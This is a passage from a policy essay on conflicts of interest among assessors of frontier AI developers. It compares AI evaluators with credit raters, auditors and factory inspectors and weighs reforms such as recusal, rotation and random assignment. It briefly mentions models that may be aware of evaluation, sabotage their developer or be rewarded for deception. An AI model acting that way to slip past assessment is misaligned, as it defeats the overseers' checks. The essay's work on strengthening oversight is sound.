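Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied a different tie, the prospect of a job, in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016). Credit analysts sometimes leave a rating agency to work for a company they have rated. The study compared these analysts' ratings of their future employers with another agency's ratings of the same companies. Before the move, the analysts' ratings became more generous relative to the other agency's, by a fraction of a notch on average (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+). The analysts did not inflate their ratings of other companies,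 so general carelessness or optimism probably doesn't explain the change.

Even repeated visits can make an assessor more lenient. For *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries. Inspectors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had inspected the same factory before. Improvements between visits probably don't explain this, because a new inspector on a second visit would see them too. Teams with more experience and training reported more violations, so general expertise seems to have helped inspectors in a way that familiarity with a particular factory did not.

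### Where ties helped

Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy found in *Sell-Side School Ties* (2010) that school ties improved analysts' recommendations on American shares. When an analyst had attended the same university as a senior manager of the company, following the recommendations earned up to 6.6% a year more than following those of analysts without such a tie.

Most of this advantage came from private information, and apparently not from better judgment of companies. In October 2000, a new American rule banned companies from giving important news to favoured analysts before everyone else. The advantage from school ties was 9.4% a year before the rule and nearly zero afterwards. It persisted in Britain, which had not changed its disclosure law in the same way. An AI assessor with a contractual right to read logs and interview randomly chosen staff gets much of this kind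 of information without personal ties, so good formal access makes ties less valuable.

Bankers also seem to benefit from knowing their borrowers. In *Friends with Money* (2012), Joseph Engelberg, Pengjie Gao and Christopher Parsons looked at loans where managers at the bank and the borrower had studied or worked together. These borrowers paid lower interest, at about the rate they would have paid with a credit rating one step higher. Their credit ratings and share prices tended to improve after the loans, which suggests that the bankers knew they were good risks or monitored them more closely, rather than favouring them at the bank's expense.

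The prospect of a new job doesn't always corrupt an assessor either. In *The Job Rating Game* (2020), Elisabeth Kempf followed the careers of credit analysts who rated mortgage securities and similar products. Investment banks that sold such securities were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been more accurate, and she found signs that the hope of such a job made analysts more careful. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) and reached a similar conclusion. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. But the researchers also found some evidence of leniency where the conflict of interest was sharper.

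### Who bears the loss, and how soon mistakes show

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the assessors differed in how much a mistake would hurt them and how soon anyone would notice it.

| Tie | Result | Who bears most of the loss | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors and their clients' directors or executives in China | Worse audits | Investors | Often years later, if at all |
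| Credit analysts and a future employer they rate | Inflated ratings | Investors | Often after the analyst has left |
| Inspectors who return to the same factory | Fewer reported violations | Workers | Perhaps never |
| Bankers and borrowers | Cheaper loans to companies that then did well | The bank | During the loan |
| Share analysts and executives | Better recommendations | Investors, though the analyst loses reputation | Within months |
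| Credit analysts and banks that hire for accuracy | More accurate ratings | Investors | Within a few years |

A banker who lends at a low rate to a bad borrower out of friendship loses the bank money, and the bank can trace the loss to the banker, but a factory inspector who overlooks a locked fire exit loses nothing unless there is a fire. The analysts' job prospects also differed. Those in the Cornaggias' study were rating the company that would hire them, so generosity could help them get the job, while Kempf's analysts had reason to build a reputation for accuracy because the banks were looking for it.

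Whether personal ties help depends partly on whether the assessor is there to advise or to monitor. Breno Schmidt studied companies whose chief executives had friends on the board. These companies did better in takeovers when the chief executive mainly needed advice, and worse when the board mainly needed to keep the chief executive in check.

No study has tested this explanation across all the trades, and the Korean auditors don't fit it well. Still, it suggests caution about personal ties in AI assessment. An assessor bears almost none of the loss from a catastrophe it failed to warn about, and catastrophes are too rare to show which assessors were accurate. In both respects, assessing broad safety claims is more like auditing accounts or inspecting factories than lending money. Ties are less worrying for narrow claims that someone else can soon check. If a friendly assessor reported that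 only 2% of attacks got past a filter, another team could repeat the attacks the following month.

### Ties between AI developers and their assessors

Many people who assess AI developers used to work for one. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she founded METR. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she left in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and that she described herself as one of the company's most openly critical employees. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before he founded AVERI. Kahn reported that AVERI has received donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, whom Brundage called "people who know where the bodies are buried", but not from the companies' executives.

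People also move from assessors to developers. When Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with colleagues in July 2025, Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. By the time of the Hugging Face break-in, both worked at OpenAI, which later fired them. Few people have both the technical and governance knowledge that audits require, and Kahn noted that AI developers often lure them away with lucrative offers.

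Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the evaluators, collected more examples in two blog posts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he mapped the connections among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Brundage and colleagues list him as a co-author from AIUC, an insurance firm.

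Some donors have links to both assessors and developers. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, which helped fund AVERI. Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some donors have since moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. He thought this missed the point, because people would still distrust an evaluator of oil companies funded by a charity that oil investors had set up.

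Some assessors also share offices with developers' staff or are friends with them. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI developers' staff, and that some people on one evaluation had "close personal relationships with AI company staff". The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed.

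None of this shows that any assessor has softened a finding. A former employee may be lenient towards old colleagues, or may have left in anger and judge the company too harshly. In a discussion of the forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, one commenter argued that critics should point to particular decisions by evaluators instead of inferring harm from their associations. That is a fair standard for accusing someone of bias. Bak-Coleman instead argues that the public can't be expected to trust assessors with so many ties, which may be true even if every assessor is honest.

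METR's record gives some reason for trust. Its November study implied that Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold for accelerated AI research, just before the company sold shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers had not expected AI to speed up research substantially, so they were not simply confirming their own beliefs. But the result was not entirely unwelcome at Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. Published criticisms also can't show how many others an assessor withheld.

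### What assessors disclose

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Its policy includes a useful test, quoted by Bak-Coleman, in which staff write down the full details of each conflict and what the conflicted person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Apollo Research also described its conflict policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

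Several evaluators have also adopted AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, which includes a checklist of possible conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, pointed out that the checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company under assessment or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has an unsigned job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He gave three examples:

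- One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November study. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, but the answer to the checklist's question about employment was still "No".
- An employee who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- A researcher who had been a consultant to OpenAI on persuasion, and whom the company credits in its system card for GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

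Scientific journals commonly ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and should do more about control by a competitor. He noted that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

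The checklist could easily close these gaps by asking about jobs, consulting and discussions about possible jobs within the past four years, and about close relationships with anyone whose work the assessor is judging. The assessor would not need to name the friend or partner.

### Does disclosure work?

Disclosure is easy and keeps every expert available, but people may not know what to do with the information. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average, while those paid for high estimates suggested about $20. When advisers paid for high estimates also had to disclose this, they suggested about $24, and the volunteers discounted their advice too little.

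The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. Professional evaluators have reputations to protect, so the experiment probably overstates the danger for them. But a reader who learns that an assessor has a friend at OpenAI still can't tell how much to adjust the conclusion. Disclosure is more useful to people who can act on it, such as a second assessor, who can check the friend's part of the work first.

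### Let connected people search and strangers decide

With recusal, a person with a conflict of interest stays out of the decisions it affects but doesn't necessarily leave the project. Bak-Coleman describes a rule that two American heart associations apply to the experts who write their medical guidelines. An expert with a relevant tie to a drug company may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

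AI assessors could divide their work in a similar way. Connected members would look for problems and record every lead, and members without ties would decide what to report. Suppose the connected members find 80% of the problems and pass all of them on, and the members without ties report 95% of what they receive. Outsiders then hear of 76% of the problems, compared with 47.5% from the stranger in the earlier example. They would still hear of more than the stranger reports as long as the connected members pass on more than 62.5% of their findings. A log that the connected members can't edit would make it harder for them to leave out an awkward finding.

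No one has properly tested this division of labour in AI, and research on recusal in other fields offers little direct evidence of its effect. It is also difficult for a team of three, in which everyone may have a tie. But it would have been simple when a METR evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic, because that one person could have stepped back from the conclusions. The study of credit analysts suggests that a possible job at the assessed company is the tie that most warrants stepping back.

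### Rotation

Rotation replaces assessors before they grow too close to a company. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit must step down after five years. The factory study supports rotating assessors.

Rotation can also improve reporting before anyone leaves. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010), Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied a bank in Argentina that normally gave each borrower a new loan officer every three years. As the change approached, the officers' reports became more accurate and contained more bad news about borrowers. An officer who hid a problem would look worse once a successor found it. For rotation to have the same effect on AI assessors, each new assessor must be able to read the previous one's evidence, including what the company redacted from the public report.

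New assessors take time to learn, however. Italy has long required companies to change audit firms after nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015) that the quality of companies' accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the new auditor's tenure. An AI company may replace its models and monitoring several times in three years. Replacing a third of an embedded team each year would be better than replacing the whole organisation, since the remaining members could teach the newcomers where to look.

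### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for people who leave a developer to become auditors and for auditors who leave to join a developer. The two rules address different problems, and one has stronger evidence than the other.

A ban on assessing a former employer prevents people from judging their friends' work, or their own, but it also excludes those who know best where the problems are. Suppose the ban lowers the share of problems a team finds from 80% to 55% and raises the share of those findings it reports from 70% to 95%. Outsiders would then hear of 52% of all problems, down from 56%, so the ban would do slight harm. If the team had reported only 60% of its findings before the ban, outsiders would have heard of 48% of all problems, and the ban would have helped. Nobody has measured these rates for AI assessors.

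If a ban on former employees acting as assessors covers only their former employer, someone who recently left OpenAI can still assess Anthropic, although if they own OpenAI shares they should take no part in the conclusions. If the ban covers every developer, it could exclude a large part of the field. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine people from audit firms, cybersecurity testing, AI safety nonprofits and universities. Such teams could do without a few former employees, but they would still need someone who knew how a frontier training run works.

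The case for making assessors wait before they join a company they have just assessed is stronger. American law makes members of an audit team wait a year before they take a top financial job at the client. Rating agencies have a weaker rule. If an analyst leaves to work for a company they helped rate in the past year, the agency must review the rating and correct it if the conflict influenced it. AI assessors could adopt both rules now, because neither excludes anyone from current work.

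A ban on joining any developer would be too broad, because it would remove the incentive for accurate work that Kempf found. Even a one-year gap before joining a single company might put people off assessment if it were unpaid. The assessor could keep paying them during that year while they worked on other companies' models.

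## Does it matter who chooses, pays and inspects the assessor?

Recusal and cooling-off periods keep individuals from judging their friends or future employers. They do little if the whole organisation depends on the company it assesses, because that company can choose a more lenient assessor next year. Factories in western India provide the best test of what happens when someone other than the assessed company chooses, pays and checks the assessor.

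### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting factories hire an outside auditor every year to measure what they release into the air and water. The auditors' reports go to the state's pollution regulator, which can fine a factory or close it. The regulator certified the auditors, limited how many factories each could audit and could strike off those who lied. But the factories chose and paid their auditors.

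Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, put 233 of them under new rules at random and left the other 240 under the old ones. The experiment ran for two years, and the new rules made four changes:

- Each factory got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
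- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, which was higher than factories usually paid.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, a practice called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). The engineers' measurements put the true share at 59%. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

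The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories, which had most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all the changes. Reports seem to have become more accurate once the bonus began, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were really happening. Separating the effects would have required several more groups of factories, each with a different combination of changes.

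Suppose an AI assessor earns $1 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report lowers its chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%. Reporting honestly then costs it $400,000 on average. If inspectors recheck a fifth of its reports and always notice a softened one, the penalty for softening has to exceed $2 million to outweigh that loss. If an independent body assigns assessors and ignores whether the developer liked the last report, honesty costs the assessor nothing and a small penalty is enough. But an assigned assessor whose work nobody rechecks has little reason to work hard. This suggests that taking the choice and payment of assessors away from the developer mainly makes them more honest about what they find, while rechecking also makes them look harder for problems.

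Back-checks were easy in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the same chimney with a probe. A second team could similarly repeat attacks on an AI model's filters. A judgement that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer would be much harder to recheck, because two competent teams could honestly disagree about it.

### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. They later began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, partly because photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. Moody's switched for corporate bonds in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models.

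John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), a study of 797 corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because it could expect larger fees or because the bonds were riskier. The study does not show which agency's ratings were more accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. But it is hard to see why accuracy alone would favor the borrowers who would pay S&P the most.

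*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, found that credit rating agencies became more lenient as competition increased. Fitch, the third-largest agency, grew from roughly a tenth of the market in the late 1990s to about a third a decade later. In industries where Fitch gained more, S&P's and Moody's ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Becker and Milbourn argue that a good reputation is worth less to an agency that expects to lose business to rivals anyway.

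This result is less secure than the one about payment, because Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang found in 2015 that Fitch's market share had no link to ratings once they allowed for other differences between industries. Competition can also help if the new rival has a different customer. Han Xia showed in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014) that S&P's ratings became more informative about a company after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began to rate it too. A donor-funded AI assessor might have the same effect on one that developers pay, if both examined the same claims.

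### Did fees or bad models cause the mortgage ratings?

The costliest failure of issuer-paid ratings came in 2008. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. The rating agencies had a conflict of interest over fees, but they also had bad models.

Banks made AAA securities out of risky mortgages by pooling the loans and dividing the pool into pieces, with the safest piece losing money only after the others had been wiped out. If two loans each have a 10% chance of default, a security that loses money only when both default has a 1% chance of loss (0.1 × 0.1) if the defaults are independent, but a 10% chance if both loans fail whenever house prices fall. The rating agencies relied on data from years of rising prices and badly underestimated how many borrowers could default together. An honest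 agency with no fee at stake could have made the same mistake. Some of the banks that created the securities evidently believed the ratings too, since they kept large amounts of them and lost billions of dollars.

Error alone doesn't explain how the agencies used their models. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from other debts. They found that a leading agency often gave AAA ratings to a larger part of a security than its own model justified. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed the least AAA, and securities with larger adjustments later had worse downgrades. If the agency had been honestly correcting its model, the adjustments should have gone in both directions and made the ratings better.

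Investors seem to have had some suspicion that rating agencies favored large issuers, which bring them more business. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found that during the boom investors paid less for mortgage securities from large issuers than for equally rated securities from small ones. But the discount did not stop the agencies from favoring large issuers, and it was far too small to cover the eventual losses.

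The evidence therefore points to both the models and the fees as causes. The models would have failed whoever paid the agencies, but the fees gave the agencies a reason to adjust the models' results upwards and no reason to look for flaws in the models. Assessors of AI developers could repeat this pattern. All of them may underestimate the effect of evaluation awareness, and those that depend on developers' fees have less reason to measure it.

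### Why no board assigns ratings

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would choose the agency that gave each mortgage security or similar product its first rating. Senator Al Franken, who proposed the board, wanted to stop issuers from shopping for the most generous agency. Gujarat's regulator later did much the same for its polluters. But the final US law, the Dodd-Frank Act, only told the SEC to study the idea and left it wide discretion over what to do next.

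The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May, but never created the board. Opponents argued that investors would take an assigned rating as the government's own judgement, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. People also disagreed about how to measure an agency's accuracy before deciding how much work it should get. The SEC instead kept a rule that makes issuers share their data with other agencies, which may then publish unsolicited ratings. Agencies have made little use of the rule because they had nobody to pay them for the work.

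The objection about accuracy is stronger for AI, where there are no default rates to look up. But a board could avoid ranking assessors by assigning them at random from a qualified list, as Gujarat did. The plan failed mainly because Congress let an agency decide whether to carry it out, when the rating agencies and many issuers opposed it.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $52 million, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. Enron had used partnerships run by its own finance chief to hide debts and losses. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and within a year Andersen had lost its clients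 and collapsed. Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents, but the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose it, but the partner who ran the audit and his Houston office could not. A large assessor with many clients may still report badly if the people who write the report depend on one client.

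Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so of the changes tested in Gujarat, the United States mostly adopted the back-checks.

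PCAOB inspectors visit the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. They choose a sample of audits, mainly risky ones, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion, but don't redo the audit. In the 2024 inspections, the auditor had too little evidence in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest American firms the figure was 20%. A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong, and because inspectors mainly choose risky audits, the average audit is probably better than these figures suggest.

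Inspections seem to improve audits. Some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, even though their audit firms had clients listed in New York. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in these countries with auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection issued more warnings that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

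An inspector can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, executives at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees the firm had hired. KPMG revised some of its working papers before the inspectors arrived. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

The board's future is also insecure, because a levy protects an inspector from the firms it inspects but not from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision because it did not fit the rules for budget bills. The SEC, which appoints the board, asked the board's chair to leave that summer. It named a new chair and several new members in January 2026, and cut the board's budget for the year by about 9%.

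### Accreditation and the PIP breast implants

An approved assessor can still miss fraud that simple checks would reveal. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to several hundred thousand women. European law required an approved assessor to examine the company's quality system. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company that the German authorities had approved for this work.

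TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors came. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or looked at PIP's business records, although a patient later argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing.

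The certifier said that PIP had deceived it and that the rules did not require more. In 2017 the European Court of Justice largely agreed about the rules, holding that certifiers had no general duty to test products, read business records or make surprise visits unless they had evidence that something was wrong. Later European rules required surprise visits at least once every five years.

TÜV Rheinland had the qualifications, staff and procedures that accreditors look for. Accreditation excluded incompetent firms but did not check whether a competent one would catch a client that cheated. An accreditor could test this by planting problems, such as a gap in a copy of an AI developer's monitoring logs, and counting how many the assessor finds.

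### Who pays for AI assessment

AI assessors have very few possible clients. An assessor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves, and the other four will notice why it left. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that, beyond the question of whether an auditor accepts a fee, an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

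METR avoids this by relying on donations. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, so OpenAI had no fee to withhold.

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had struggled to hire researchers despite its fundraising. A new fund for assessors would face the same shortage of researchers, at least for the first few years.

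METR also still relies on developers for free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. In the spring of 2026 an attacker stole a key to METR's account with an unnamed developer and used it for three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the stolen credits would have cost about $600,000. METR had trouble distinguishing the attacker's use from its own because its researchers routinely use models so heavily.

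Donors can bias an assessor too. Donors who want to reduce AI risks may be more impressed by alarming findings than by reassuring ones, which gives an assessor a reason to raise false alarms. METR has repeatedly concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, which suggests that it has resisted this pressure. A mix of donors with different views would still be safer than one large donor.

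Other assessors do take developers' money. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for favourable results, but an assessor may still worry about getting the next contract. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this statement call the assessor "Supplier" and require OpenAI's written approval before the assessor publishes research based on the work. They also treat the agreement's terms as confidential, so an assessor bound by them might need permission to disclose them.

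Some embedded assessors have better terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for six weeks of work at OpenAI, which will provide computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the full report. However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

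Transluce also hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, whose details are not final. It will therefore write its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it for the second assessment. An assessor that takes no fee can still want to be invited back, especially if its reputation and donations depend on working inside the leading companies. OpenAI could remove this pressure by committing to the second assessment before it sees the results of the first.

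Goodfire has a more ordinary commercial interest. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand the security breaches. According to a summary of that report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February, less than a quarter of the price under discussion. Goodfire's managers still turned OpenAI down, because they thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

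Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it is independent of OpenAI, but its reason for refusing makes OpenAI a potential large customer. If the talks resumed, Goodfire's owners could also gain about four times Goodfire's February valuation by staying on good terms with OpenAI, the company they are assessing. The $1 million that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 is a minor conflict by comparison.

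Anthropic decided to pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic said the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term funding "should come from pooled or government sources".

Developers may also have good reason to choose a strict assessor, because a favourable report from a known critic is worth more to them than one from a firm nobody trusts. But this incentive lasts only while outsiders can tell strict assessors from lenient ones. Investors had decades of default records to judge credit rating agencies by, and still trusted overly lenient AAA ratings on mortgage securities.

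### Remedies on offer

Reformers have proposed several ways to reduce developers' control over their assessors. Most of these proposals would change only one or two of the things the Gujarat trial changed together.

| Proposal | Who would choose the assessor | Who would pay | Who would check the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The developer, unless the fund's managers do | Developers or donors together | Nobody, unless the fund arranges it |
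| Compulsory levy | Whoever the law names | Developers, by a fixed formula | Whoever the law names |
| Assignment by a third party | An independent body, perhaps at random | Could remain the developer | A separate inspector, if there is one |
| "Auditor of auditors" | The developer | Usually the developer | The new body |
| Government-licensed verifiers | Probably the developer, from a list | Probably the developer | The licensing authority |
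| Industry body | The body | Its members | A regulator, in the case of brokers |
| AI Evaluator Forum standard (AEF-1) | The developer | Developers or donors | Mostly readers, using the assessor's own disclosures |

A pooled fund breaks the link between one report and one fee. But if the fund is voluntary, a developer can leave after a bad report, and other members may follow to save money. A compulsory levy would prevent this and could be small. A charge of 0.1% on the $81 billion that Anthropic sought from investors in November would raise $81 million, enough for about 80 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, the minimum that Brundage and colleagues give.

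Assignment by a third party has the best experimental support but is harder to arrange for AI developers than for factories in Gujarat. Hundreds of factories needed roughly the same measurements, whereas only a few teams can judge whether a training run rewarded deception. Excluding teams with conflicts of interest might leave two candidates for a random draw, or none. In a workable version, an independent body would pick the assessor from a short list, and the developer could object in writing on grounds such as security or ties to a competitor. The body would publish how often each developer objected.

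Brundage and colleagues propose several of these reforms together, including standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Standard terms are already needed at OpenAI, which gives its four assessors very different amounts of time and access, as Mother Jones objected. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until it exists, they suggest that companies, donors, investors and insurers fund public reviews of audit quality.

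The PCAOB's record supports this idea, but its inspectors compare an auditor's work with detailed standards for how much evidence is enough, and AI auditing has no such standards yet. An inspector of AI audits could still begin with basic questions, such as whether the assessor tested the right model, whether its records support its conclusions and whether it disclosed every limit on its access. The inspector should not announce which audits it will inspect until the assessor can no longer change the files.

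Fathom wants governments to license "independent verification organisations" that would test whether developers meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026 with drafting help from Fathom, includes such organisations, and some states have begun to adopt them. OpenAI supports this part of the bill. But licensed verifiers would still depend on developers for revenue if developers chose and paid them. PIP's certifier had government approval, and PIP still chose and paid it. How well licensing works depends largely on whether the licensing authority rechecks verifiers' work and is willing to revoke a licence.

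In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). FINRA's members pay for it, but most brokers who deal with the public have to belong, and the SEC oversees its rules. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry. An AI body without legal backing could do neither to a developer that left.

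FINRA's record also shows why the scope of such a body matters. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without exposing his fraud. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that examiners had missed some warning signs, but also that the fraud ran through an advisory business outside FINRA's jurisdiction. A body that tested AI models only before release would similarly miss what the models did during training and internal use.

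The AI Evaluator Forum's standard is the only item in the table that assessors already use. It requires them to state the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest, but assessors wrote the standard and fill in the checklist themselves. Back-checks would improve it at little cost. The Forum could pay an outsider to compare a random fifth of the checklists with the underlying contracts and staff records, then publish the errors.

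Assurance firms, which examine companies' controls for a fee, mostly argue for accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the White House Accord because it calls for independent assessors without defining who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of assessors' work. She is right that the Accord leaves these questions open and that a firm should not judge a safeguard it helped design. But Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses, so stricter entry rules could bring it customers and keep out smaller rivals. An employee of the testing company UL Solutions also helped write the proposal for an auditor of auditors.

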